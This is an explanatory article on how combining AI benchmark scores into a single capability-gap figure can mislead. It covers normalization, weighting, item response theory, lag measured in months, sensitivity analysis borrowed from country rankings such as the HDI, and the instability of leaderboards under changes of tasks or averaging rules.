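# How combining benchmark scores into one capability gap number can mislead

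## What a capability gap figure is and how one is made

A capability gap figure is a single number for how far one AI model, or group of models, trails another. Researchers run the models on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), combine each model's scores into one number, called a composite index, and state the difference in points, percent or months. Most published figures compare Chinese models with American ones, or open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which users can access only through the developer.

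The figures for 2025 and 2026 vary widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best US model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, and describes the gap as "effectively closed". A month later the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about 8 months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models released by then. The research group Epoch AI publishes separate averages for the two comparisons. An independent analysis of 17 benchmarks found a shorter lag on public tests than on held-out tests, whose tasks stay private so that developers cannot train on them.

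| Source | What it compares | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Best Chinese model with best US model, by users' votes | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading US models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models with US models | Since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models with closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
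| Epoch AI | Open-weight models with closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Independent analysis | Open-weight with closed, public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Independent analysis | Open-weight with closed, held-out benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

The figures disagree partly because some compare open models with closed ones and others compare China with the US. A strong open-weight release from an American company can narrow the first gap without improving China's position. But the two comparisons overlap heavily because, as Epoch AI points out, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading US ones are closed. The first two rows of the table also cover almost the same question, a month apart. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from how people build the figures.

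The steps for calculating a capability gap between AI models are roughly to choose the benchmarks, run the models, normalize the scores, weight them, combine them into one number per model, subtract one number from the other, and convert the difference into percent or months. Statisticians who rank countries have followed much the same procedure for decades, and the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) sets it out in ten steps.

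### Choosing benchmarks and running models

The choice of tests can determine the size of the gap before any scores are combined. In CAISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 96% on PUMaC 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. The two models would look equal on an index made of tests like PUMaC 2024 and far apart on one made of tests like PortBench.

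PUMaC 2024 is a saturated benchmark, meaning that leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Including saturated tests in an index shrinks the gaps between models, but dropping them can leave older models without scores, since nobody may have run those models on the newer tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a study for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, split the history of language models into three eras and chose new benchmarks for each. This keeps every test informative in its own period, but a point in one era is not the same unit as a point in another. The study sets a 12.1-point gap at the start of the second era beside a 35.8-point gap at the start of the first, even though the two were measured on different benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead used a statistical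 model to put 38 benchmarks, easy and hard, on one scale.

Scores also depend on how much text the evaluator lets the model produce before answering, and on the scaffold, which is the software through which the model uses tools and works in steps. CAISI notes that its results on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software engineering, tend to be lower than other evaluators', and gives the prompt, scaffold and budget as likely reasons. Two indices can therefore include the same benchmark but use different scores for the same model.

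Many scores are also missing. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, under a fifth of the 6,802 possible. Someone building an index from such data has to leave models out, use only the few tests that all the models share, or estimate the missing scores. The OECD handbook warns that estimating missing values is "both seductive and dangerous", because the finished table looks complete.

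### Normalizing, weighting and averaging

Normalization means rescaling scores from different benchmarks so that a builder can combine them. It is needed when one test gives a percentage and another a task length in minutes, and also when every score is a percentage, because five points on an easy test and five points on a very hard one are different achievements. A common method, min-max rescaling, subtracts the lowest score any model got on the test, then divides by the difference between the highest and lowest scores, so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. Cloutier and colleagues instead set the best result at 100 and scored every other model relative to it. Stanford HAI uses human performance as the 100% mark in one of its charts.

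A weight is the share that a benchmark or a domain gets in the combined score. The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements", and that includes equal weights, because a builder still has to decide what to weight equally. Of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's published results, three test mathematics and one tests abstract reasoning. Weighting each benchmark equally would give mathematics a third of the total and abstract reasoning a ninth. CAISI instead weights five domains equally, so each of the two gets a fifth.

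Aggregation is the rule that turns the weighted scores into one number. The ordinary average adds them up and divides. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root (for three scores, the cube root). In an invented example of how much the result can depend on these decisions, two models, A and B, take three tests along with a group of other models.

| | Lowest and highest score in the group | Model A | Model B | Gap |
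|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | 70 to 90 | 90 | 80 | A by 10 |
| Mathematics test | 30 to 80 | 80 | 60 | A by 20 |
| Software test | 0 to 40 | 10 | 30 | B by 20 |
| **Raw average** | | 60.0 | 56.7 | **A by 3.3** |
| **Average after min-max rescaling (× 100)** | | 75.0 | 61.7 | **A by 13.3** |
| **Geometric mean of raw scores** | | 41.6 | 52.4 | **B by 10.8** |

All three summaries use the same six results. Min-max rescaling makes A's lead four times as large, mostly because the whole group's scores on the knowledge test fall within 20 points, so A's 10-point advantage there becomes half of the range. The rescaled lead also depends on which other models are included. Adding one weak model that scores 50 on the knowledge test reduces A's lead from 13.3 to 5.0, even though A's and B's own scores stay the same.

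In the raw average, A's 20-point lead in mathematics exactly cancels B's 20-point lead in software. This offsetting of weakness on one test by strength on another is called compensation. A's overall lead therefore comes entirely from the knowledge test, the one closest to saturation. The weights determine how many points on one test make up for a point lost on another, whatever the builder meant them to express. B would be ahead if the software test carried more than about 43% of the weight in the raw average, rather than a third.

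The geometric mean depends on the ratios between scores, so B's threefold lead on software tasks outweighs A's smaller proportional leads on the other two tests. A high score on one test can still make up for a low score on another, though less than with the arithmetic mean, and a zero on any test makes the whole score zero. Whether an index should allow this compensation depends on its purpose. Someone choosing a model for general office use may accept slightly weaker mathematics in exchange for slightly better software skill. Neither mean is much help to someone worried about a single dangerous ability, who would do better to look at the score on that ability.

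### Estimating ability with item response theory

Average scores are misleading when models have taken different tests. Item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, on one scale.

Suppose Ana takes an easy exam and gets 73% of the questions right, while Ben takes a hard exam and gets 50%. On raw percentages Ana is ahead. A third student, Chen, takes both exams and gets 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Chen's pair of results makes it possible to work out how much harder the second exam is. In the simplest version of IRT, which CAISI uses with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions, the probability of a correct answer is

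p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the student's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Put the easy questions at δ = 0, and treat all the questions within an exam as equally hard. Ana and Chen then both have θ = 1, because σ(1) is 0.73. Chen's 27% on the hard exam equals σ(−1), so the hard questions sit at δ = 2. Ben's 50% equals σ(0), so his ability matches the difficulty of his exam, and θ = 2. Ben is the stronger student by one unit, which means that his odds of solving any given question are about 2.7 times Ana's.

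Evaluators often restate θ on an Elo-style scale, named after the chess ratings, where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten. CAISI uses an equivalent scale, on which a 200-point increase multiplies the odds by roughly three.

IRT still allows compensation. If every model attempts every question, this simplest version ranks them in the same order as their (weighted) total of correct answers, so A would still beat B in the invented example if the three tests had the same number of questions. IRT adds a principled way of handling missing results, and a unit that means the same thing at the top of the scale as at the bottom, provided that one number per model is a fair description. Ho and colleagues say that this description is not fully accurate and that they adopted it for simplicity.

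### From a difference to percent or months

Subtracting one model's index score from another's gives a gap in points, which means little to readers who do not know the scale. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports the gap between open-weight and closed models as three points on one index, five points on another, and about 4.4 months.

To express a capability gap as a percentage, you divide the lead by a base score. Stanford HAI's 2.7% is a lead of 39 rating points divided by the Chinese model's rating of 1,464. Expressing the gap in months requires a history of when the leading models reached each level, and there are two kinds of month figures.

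The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier reached the trailing model's current level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates it for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a level that Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3, the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed, although the model and its score were the same. A lag measured at release can therefore differ by a month from one measured "today" for the same model, and readers can seldom tell from a headline which one it gives.

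The forward-looking lag is how long the trailing group will need to reach today's frontier. On December 3 that frontier was Claude Fable 5.2, at 368 on the same index, so the lag was the time from then until an open-weight model scores 368. People planning ahead usually care about this lag, but they can only forecast it.

The two lags are equal only when both sides advance at the same speed. Mozilla's figures for the length of task that a model can complete allow a rough calculation of each lag. Closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, and their task length doubles every 5.5 months, so they were at the open models' present level about 4.4 months ago. The task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months. If that pace holds, they will reach the closed models' present level in about 3.1 months.

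Measuring the gap also requires a rule for when a trailing model has caught up. Epoch AI counts a closed model as matched when its lead over the open-weight model is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which gives the four-month gap in the table. If the open-weight model's estimated score had to be strictly higher, the gap would be six months.

### Why people want one number

Combining scores involves many decisions, but it produces a figure short enough for a minister or a journalist to use. They can use "8 months" but not a grid of nine benchmarks by four models. A combined index can also span several generations of tests and so show a long trend, which a single test cannot do because benchmarks saturate within years or even months, as Ho and colleagues observe.

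The best reason to combine benchmark scores may be that separate scores are easy to cherry-pick. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro beats Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and loses on five, so an advocate for either model could quote only the scores that favor it. A composite makes this harder, but only if its builder chooses the tests and weights before seeing the results, as CAISI did with its benchmark suite. Otherwise the builder can cherry-pick the tests and weights instead.

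Economists and statisticians argued long ago over whether to combine indicators into a single country index. The "non-aggregators" would publish a good set of indicators without combining them, because they regard any weighting as arbitrary. The OECD handbook does not settle the dispute, but it says an index can be valid without an objective way to set weights, as long as the builder discloses the whole process and checks how much the result depends on it.

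## Country rankings: where sensitivity analysis of composite indices comes from

Uncertainty analysis means recomputing an index under other choices its builder could reasonably have made, to see how much the result changes. Sensitivity analysis means finding which of those choices caused the change. Both come from the study of mathematical models. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), who wrote the handbook on composite indicators with the OECD, brought them to country rankings. A government that drops three places in a ranking wants to know whether its performance or the formula is responsible.

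### Recomputing the Technology Achievement Index

Their usual test case is the Technology Achievement Index (TAI), which the United Nations introduced in 2001 to compare how well countries create and spread technology. It combines eight indicators: patents, royalties, internet hosts, technology exports, telephone lines, electricity use, years of schooling and enrollment in science and engineering. The UN took logarithms of the telephone and electricity figures, used min-max rescaling to put every indicator between 0 and 1, and weighted all eight equally.

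Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, treated the normalization, the weighting scheme and the weights as uncertain. In each run of their Monte Carlo simulation, a computer randomly picks a way of normalizing the data, a way of deriving weights from experts' opinions and one set of weights, then scores and ranks all the countries. After thousands of runs, each country has a distribution of ranks instead of a single rank. A narrow distribution means that the country's position hardly depends on these choices.

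Experts disagree widely about the weights. *Creating composite indicators with DEA and robustness analysis* (Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues, 2006) reports a JRC survey in which 21 people each divided a budget of points among the eight indicators. No two proposed the same weights, and none proposed the equal weights that the UN had used. Technology exports received between 9% and 33% of the points, and royalties between 0% and 30%. The panel agreed only that telephones and electricity mattered less than the rest.

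The invented example of models A and B, with its knowledge, mathematics and software tests, is simple enough to calculate the results of such a simulation exactly. If every possible set of three weights is equally likely, A beats B in 67% of runs with the average of raw scores, in 72% with the average after min-max rescaling, and in only 28% with the geometric mean of raw scores. If the builder is also equally likely to use each of the three methods, A comes first in 56% of runs. These figures include extreme weightings that few builders would defend, such as 95% on a single test. A simulation limited to moderate weights would give different figures.

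### How much each choice contributes

Variance-based sensitivity analysis divides up the spread of results among the choices behind it. Call the result Y (a country's rank, say, or one model's lead over another) and call the choices X₁, X₂ and so on. The first-order effect of choice i is

S_i = V(E[Y|X_i]) / V(Y)

where V means variance and E means average. To calculate it, you fix choice i at one of its options, average Y over all the other choices, and repeat for each option. S_i is the variance of those averages as a share of the total variance. It is also the share of the variance that you would expect to remove by settling choice i and leaving the rest open.

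The total effect is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if you settled every choice except i:

T_i = E[V(Y|all choices except X_i)] / V(Y)

When the choices are independent, T_i is at least as large as S_i. The difference is due to interaction, where the effect of choice i depends on the builder's other choices.

The following table shows A's lead over B, in points, under two normalizations and two sets of weights.

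| | Equal weights | Half the weight on software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 3.3 | −2.5 | 0.4 |
| Min-max rescaling (× 100) | 13.3 | −2.5 | 5.4 |
| **Average** | 8.3 | −2.5 | 2.9 |

If all four combinations are equally likely, the variance of the lead is 41.8. The two row averages have a variance of 6.3, so the first-order effect of normalization is 6.3/41.8, or 15%. The two column averages have a variance of 29.3, so the first-order effect of the weights is 70%. The remaining 15% is interaction, because rescaling adds 10 points to A's lead under equal weights but none when the software test carries half the weight. Each choice's total effect includes this interaction, so the total effect is 30% for normalization and 85% for the weights. Looking only at first-order effects would therefore underestimate how much normalization can matter. A choice can be safely dropped from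 the analysis only if its total effect is close to zero.

These percentages depend heavily on which options the analyst includes. If the second set of weights gives the software test 40% instead of 50%, A's lead in that column becomes 1 point on raw scores and 7 points after rescaling. The first-order effect of normalization then rises from 15% to 74%, and that of the weights falls from 70% to 22%. A claim that "weights matter more than normalization" is therefore incomplete without the range of weights that the analyst tried. The leads are also in different units, because a raw point is not the same as a rescaled point. Using ranks as the result avoids this problem but ignores how large the leads are.

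### Why a weight is not the same as influence

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013) show in *Ratings and rankings* that a component's weight in an index usually differs from its share of influence on the result, although most readers take a weight of 20% to mean that the component accounts for a fifth of it. They apply the first-order formula to a finished index, with Y as a country's overall score, X_i as its score on one component, and the variance measured across countries. S_i is then the fraction of the variation in overall scores that would disappear, on average, if every country had the same score on that component.

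Their example is a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, weighted equally. If the three scores are uncorrelated but publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1, publications account for 78% of the variance in the overall rating, and teaching and administration for about 11% each. The dean can fix this by standardizing the scores so that all three have the same variance. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, the three scores still have unequal influence after standardizing. The first-order effect is then 66% for each of those two and 23% for publications. (The effects can add up to more than 100% when components are correlated.) A researcher could fairly complain that publications count about a third as much as teaching, even though the formula gives them equal weight.

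Paruolo and colleagues found similar mismatches in published indices.

| Index | Component | Weight | First-order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times Higher Education Supplement university ranking, 2008 | Opinions of employers | 10% | 54% |
| | Teacher/student ratio | 20% | 21% |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | Life expectancy | 33% | 80% |
| | Enrollment in education | 11% | 81% |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable use of resources | 29% | 64% |
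| | Sustainable world | 29% | 6% |

In the university ranking, the component meant to capture teaching has less than half the influence of employers' opinions, despite having twice the weight. The Human Development Index (HDI), which the UN publishes to compare health, education and income across countries, had weights ranging from 11% to 33% in 2009, yet its four indicators were about equally influential. They correlate so strongly that each one puts the countries in roughly the same order. In such cases, according to the study, "the weights are little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, by contrast, some components are negatively correlated, so a country that scores high on one tends to score low on another.

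Changing the weights often cannot fix the mismatch. Paruolo and colleagues started from the importance that each index's builders had declared and calculated the weights that would produce it. Under a linear approximation, there is exactly one solution if weights may be negative. For four of the five indices they tried, some of the weights were negative, so no set of nonnegative weights could produce the declared importance. The 2009 HDI is one of the four, because even with a weight of zero, enrollment would keep much of its influence: countries with high enrollment also tend to have high life expectancy, literacy and income. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, where making the last two components in the table equally influential would take a weight of 16% on the first and 41% on the second.

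A low first-order effect can be appropriate. If every country does about equally well on a component, that component should contribute little to the differences in their overall scores, however important it is. Its weight still sets the rate at which a gain in another component offsets a loss in this one. Builders wrongly present that rate as a measure of importance when they ask experts to give more points to the indicators that matter more.

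Normalization can also change the effective weights unintentionally. *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators* (Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues, 2024) looked at indices whose builders fix a floor and a ceiling for each indicator in advance. The European Commission's Digital Economy and Society Index, for example, set the ceiling for the share of companies using AI at 75%. Denmark led on that indicator with only 24%, which gave it 32 points out of 100. Lowering the ceiling to 39% would raise Denmark to about 62 points and widen every gap between countries on that indicator, just as a larger weight would. That change alone moves Denmark past Finland into first place overall and swaps France with Germany and Hungary with Slovakia, even though the official weights stay the same.

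### Comparisons that hold under every allowed weighting

An analyst can look for comparisons that do not depend on the weights, instead of measuring how much the weights matter. Foster, McGillivray and Seth, in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indicators*, call a comparison robust over a set of weights if no weighting in that set reverses it. If the set contains every possible weighting, ranking A above B is robust exactly when A scores at least as high as B on every component. Such a comparison also holds under any normalization that keeps the order of scores on each component, so the index's builder does not have to defend the normalization either.

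In the 2004 HDI, Australia led Sweden by 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same margin. The published table doesn't show that Australia's lead is more robust. Australia was ahead of Sweden in health, education and income, so it leads under any weighting. Ireland was ahead of Canada in education and income but behind in health. Moving 5 percentage points of weight from education and 5 from income to health puts Canada ahead.

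Foster and colleagues measure how robust a lead is with

r* = Δ₀ / (Δ₀ + Δₘ)

where Δ₀ is the lead under the original weights and Δₘ is the leader's largest deficit on any single component. For Ireland and Canada that is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.037), or 0.14. For Australia and Sweden Δₘ is zero, and r* is 1. With three equally weighted components, r* converts into a rule about the weights: the leader stays ahead as long as each component keeps at least (1 − r*)/3 of the total. Ireland's lead is therefore safe if health, education and income each get about 29% or more, which leaves very little room below the original 33%.

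Over all 177 countries, 69.8% of the pairwise comparisons in the 2004 HDI hold under every possible weighting. The share rises to 91.8% if each component must get at least a quarter of the weight. Strong correlations among the components explain much of this, since a country that is ahead on one is usually ahead on the others too. Among the top ten countries, only 4 of the 45 comparisons hold under every weighting, and 21 of the 45 hold when each component gets at least a quarter. Scores at the top are close together, so small differences on one component decide the order. The weights therefore matter most at the top of the HDI, which is also the part of a ranking that people pay most attention to.

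Adding components also leaves fewer comparisons fully robust. The 2008 Environmental Performance Index, another country ranking, can be broken down into two, six or ten components without changing any country's overall score. The share of fully robust comparisons is 47.4% with two components, 4.2% with six and 1.5% with ten.

Another way to deal with disputed weights is to give each country the weights that suit it best. In the "benefit of the doubt" method that Cherchye and colleagues use, a computer finds the weights that make each country's score as high as possible, provided no country scores above 1 with those weights. A country that scores below 1 even with these weights would not come first under any weighting. The method also makes normalization unnecessary, because changing an indicator's units only changes the weight the computer assigns to it. Its weakness is that all of a country's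 weight can go to its one good indicator. To prevent this, Cherchye and colleagues use the experts' opinions to set upper and lower limits on each indicator's share of the score.

*Rank-optimal weighting* (2016) applies a similar idea to ranks, to find the weights that place a given country as high as possible in the OECD's Better Life Index. The OECD does not set fixed weights for that index, which keeps readers from focusing on a single ranking.

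### When a composite index is worth using

None of these researchers conclude that people should stop making indices. Foster and colleagues write that they aim to help people interpret rankings, and they defend equal weights as the natural starting point when nobody knows the right ones. The OECD handbook says composite indices help the public hold governments to account. It compares them to mathematical models, which depend more on the modeler's craft than on universal rules. On this view, an index should be judged by whether it suits its purpose and whether other experts accept it.

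Besides disclosure and robustness checks, the handbook calls for builders to start from a theory of what they are measuring and choose indicators to fit it, rather than combining whatever data they have. They should also examine how the indicators relate to each other before weighting them, and make scores traceable to their components. The handbook presents the result as a starting point for discussion and advises against basing policy decisions on a rank alone.

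Some evidence suggests that this kind of scrutiny improves indices. The makers of the Sustainable Society Index discussed its imbalance with Paruolo and colleagues, who judged the 2010 version considerably better. The 2010 HDI, which the UN rebuilt around three equally weighted components, was the best balanced of the six indices in their study. The UN also switched from the arithmetic to the geometric mean that year, but the index would have been just as balanced with the arithmetic mean, because the three components had similar variances and correlations.

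Some index builders now publish these checks themselves. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), a country ranking, reports how its results change when equal weights replace its own weights of 60%, 10% and 30%, when the ranking uses the indicators directly, and when a geometric mean replaces the arithmetic one. These changes make an important difference for a few countries, mainly in the middle of the ranking. Its makers still use the arithmetic mean, arguing that in such a young field, strength in one area should be able to offset weakness in another.

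### The Global AI Index under thousands of weightings

Tortoise Media's Global AI Index ranks 62 countries by their AI activity and does not test AI models. The 2023 edition has seven components: research (26% of the weight), commercial ventures (24%), talent (15%), development (14%), infrastructure (11%), operating environment (6%) and government strategy (4%). Tortoise describes these weights as subjective and based them partly on how complete the data were.

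Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, recomputed the ranking with random weights, as if nothing were known about the right ones. From the simulations they took the probability that each country beats each other country, and built a new ranking from those pairwise results. (Pairwise results can go round in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, a problem that also arises on model leaderboards. They used a rule from voting theory to resolve such cases.)

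The US stayed first, China second and Singapore third. South Korea rose from 6th to 4th and Germany from 8th to 5th, while the UK fell from 4th to 7th. Israel and Switzerland dropped out of the top ten. About 30% of all pairs of countries in the full list changed order. Some positions depend on tiny differences in the weights. For example, moving one percentage point of weight from operating environment to infrastructure makes Canada and South Korea trade places.

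Random weights are a severe and arguably unfair test. On average they give government strategy a seventh of the total weight, whereas Tortoise gave it 4%, so part of the UK's fall reflects a different view of what counts as AI activity. Campello and colleagues also ran a version that kept Tortoise's order of importance and varied only the sizes of the weights. They describe their new ranking as more robust than the original because it lies closer to the simulated rankings, but they derived it from those same simulations, so this is to be expected.

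Tortoise also counts the same strength three times to some extent, because research, commercial ventures and development together have 64% of the weight and the correlation between any two of them is above 0.8. Campello and colleagues corrected for such overlaps while keeping Tortoise's weights. In the version they consider fairer, the top four countries kept their places, Canada swapped places with South Korea, and Israel swapped places with Germany.

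The ranking of the US above China is about as robust as any result in this literature, but it concerns talent, investment and research output, and is weak evidence of how far the best Chinese model trails the best American one. The US could also come first under every weighting while its lead doubled or halved from one weighting to the next, so testing a claim such as "8 months behind" requires recomputing the lead under each one.

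## Academic leaderboards: what changes when the tasks or the averaging rule change

Machine-learning researchers have done this kind of recomputation on leaderboards, which rank models by their combined results on several tasks. Most of these experiments test whether the models' order changes, so they are more directly relevant to which model is ahead than to the size of its lead.

### Dropping tasks

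*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked 55 models by their average score on different subsets of SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language understanding. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tests, six different models came first at least once, and there were almost 60 different versions of the top three. Many of the models were variants of one basic design, so their scores were probably close together, and that makes changes of order more likely.

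"The Benchmark Lottery" also reports similar effects outside language. On Long Range Arena, which tests how well efficient models handle long inputs, leaving out a single task could change the winner. On a benchmark of 19 image tasks, the rankings of 32 models on individual tasks had an average correlation of about 0.60 with the overall ranking, so on average a single-task ranking and the overall ranking put roughly 80% of model pairs in the same order. Some tasks had a negative correlation with the overall ranking. The type of average also mattered for programs that play Atari games. The mean and the median ranked them differently because a few games with scores far above human level dominate the mean.

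Rankings can change even when the questions stay the same. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) made small changes to popular multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects. Reordering the answer choices or changing how the evaluator reads the model's answer moved models by up to eight places.

### Mean win rate and the third model

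Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) long used mean win rate, which is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged across tasks. This rule ignores the size of score differences. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, chose it because their tasks use different metrics, such as the share of exactly correct answers on one and a translation-quality score on another, and an average of such metrics has no clear meaning. A win, by contrast, means the same thing on every task. They acknowledge that a model's win rate depends on which other models are on the leaderboard.

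Because of that dependence, adding a third model, R, reverses the order of models P and Q in the invented five-test example below.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place on tests 1, 2 and 3 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Place on tests 4 and 5 | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| **Win rate with only P and Q** | **60%** | **40%** | |
| **Win rate with all three** | **60%** | **70%** | **20%** |

Without R, P beats Q on three of the five tests, a win rate of 60%. With R, each model has ten comparisons. P beats R only on the first three tests and stays at 60%, while Q beats R on all five and rises from 40% to 70%. Adding R puts Q in first place, even though nobody would choose R over Q.

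A new model can also change the size of a lead without changing the order. If R came last on all five tests, P would have a win rate of 80% and Q 70%, so P's lead would fall from 20 points to 10. With nine such models in total, the lead would be 2 points. A gap in win rates is therefore a poor measure of how far one model trails another.

The same kind of reversal occurs on real data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 models on the world history questions in MMLU by averaging their places on accuracy, speed and answer length. Apart from ties, this gives the same order as mean win rate. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, GPT-3.5 rose to fourth and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, because Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5. They found reversals like this in 44 of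 MMLU's 57 subjects.

### What Arrow's theorem does and does not rule out

Mean win rate violates a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two models should depend only on how each task orders those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every method of combining rankings has to give up this principle or something else desirable. Think of each task as a voter who ranks the models. With at least two tasks and three models, no rule can turn every possible combination of task rankings into a complete, consistent overall ranking and also meet all three of these conditions:

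- If every task ranks P above Q, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of P and Q depends only on how each task orders P and Q.
- No single task always determines the overall order regardless of the others.

Pairwise majority, which ranks P above Q if P wins on more tasks, meets all three conditions but does not always produce a consistent ranking. When models are compared on accuracy, speed and answer length on MMLU's formal logic questions, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three criteria, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Whichever of these models is ranked first, another beats it on two criteria.

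Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, but real benchmarks produce only some of them. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues tested pairwise majority on nearly 200,000 combinations of models, metrics and MMLU subjects. It gave a consistent ranking in 94% of them, compared with the 67% expected from random rankings. One explanation is that models often line up along a single axis, such as size, and each metric ranks models highest in one region of the axis and lower the further they are from it. When rankings have this structure, majority voting over an odd number of metrics can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

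The success rate was 100% for sets of three accuracy metrics and 81% for one accuracy metric combined with two measures of efficiency. Neither combination closely resembles an index of AI capability. The accuracy metrics graded the same answers in slightly different ways, so they were almost certain to agree, and the efficiency measures, speed and answer length, are not abilities. An index that combines tests of mathematics, software and knowledge probably falls somewhere in between. Most of the sets also had only three to five models, and sets with more models had less of the structure that guarantees a consistent ranking.

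Several researchers have proposed replacing averages with voting rules. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers a set of rules that can handle missing scores and take account of users' priorities. *What are the best systems?* (2022) uses Kemeny rankings, which contradict as few of the pairwise results on individual tasks as possible. In its experiments, this method was more robust than the mean and often led to different conclusions about which systems were best. Kemeny rankings and pairwise majority both put P first, whether or not R is included. But Arrow's theorem also applies to Kemeny rankings, and in other cases adding a model can reverse the order of models already ranked.

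The theorem doesn't cover averages of scores, because they use more information than the order on each task. Adding R cannot change the average raw score of P or Q. *Absolute Ranking* (2024), a study of tests for optimization algorithms, recommends avoiding the theorem in this way, since benchmark builders have the raw numbers, unlike people counting votes.

But an average is meaningful only if the scores being averaged have comparable units. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) points out that a shared percentage scale does not guarantee this. Min-max rescaling does not solve the problem, and it makes the result depend on the other models, as it did with A and B. A one-dimensional model of capability is another attempt to create a common unit.

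### Diversity makes rankings less stable

Zhang and Hardt also measured how unstable real leaderboards are. They define the diversity of a benchmark as the amount of disagreement between the rankings on its tasks. For n tasks and m models, it is

D = 1 − 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (n²(m³ − m))

where Rᵢ is the sum of model i's places across all the tasks and R̄ is the average of those sums. D is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and 1 if the models' places average out to be equal. In the example above, the sums are 9 for P, 8 for Q and 13 for R, so D is 0.72.

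They measure sensitivity by how far they can shift the overall ranking with changes that should not matter. For benchmarks that average scores, they simulate replacing some of the correct answers in a task's answer key with random ones. Suppose two models score 80% and 60% on a four-option test. After randomizing half the answer key, they would score about 52.5% and 42.5%. Their order is the same, but the difference between their scores is halved, so the test has half as much influence on the average. Searching for the most disruptive mix of random answers therefore amounts to searching for the most disruptive task weights.

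For benchmarks that use mean win rate, they keep the top 20% of models, then search the other 80% for the models whose addition most changes the ranking of that top 20%.

On the seven benchmarks that average scores, diversity and sensitivity were closely related, with a correlation of 0.96.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models reversed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
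| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% |

The correlation was weaker, at 0.61, for the eleven benchmarks that use mean win rate. On more than half of them, adding models could move a model in the top 20% by at least half the length of that top group. Seven of the eleven benchmarks had only 26 models, so their top 20% was about five models and a move of half its length could be as small as two places.

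Part of this relationship follows from logic, because if every task ranks the models in the same order, changing the weights cannot change the overall ranking. In the experiments, real benchmarks also showed the trade-off, falling roughly on a straight line between an artificial benchmark with one task copied 100 times and another with random scores.

Zhang and Hardt's worst cases are also extreme, because the two researchers let one task count at least 100 times as much as another. When they limited the ratio to two, they could still reverse the order of 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and move one model about 45 places out of 100. That leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, combined varied tests of common sense, mathematics and science, and almost anyone could enter a model.

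SuperGLUE looks stable in Zhang and Hardt's study, but the winner changed often when Dehghani and colleagues dropped tasks from it. The two studies compared different models. Zhang and Hardt used 28 from the public leaderboard, which restricted entry, while Dehghani and colleagues used 55, many of them variants of one design. Stability therefore depends on the models being compared as well as on the tests. A benchmark that reliably separates models of different generations may still be unable to rank close rivals.

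Adding varied tests to a capability index makes it describe overall ability better, but the more models' relative scores differ from test to test, the more the result depends on the tests' weights.

### Which averaging rule is hardest to game

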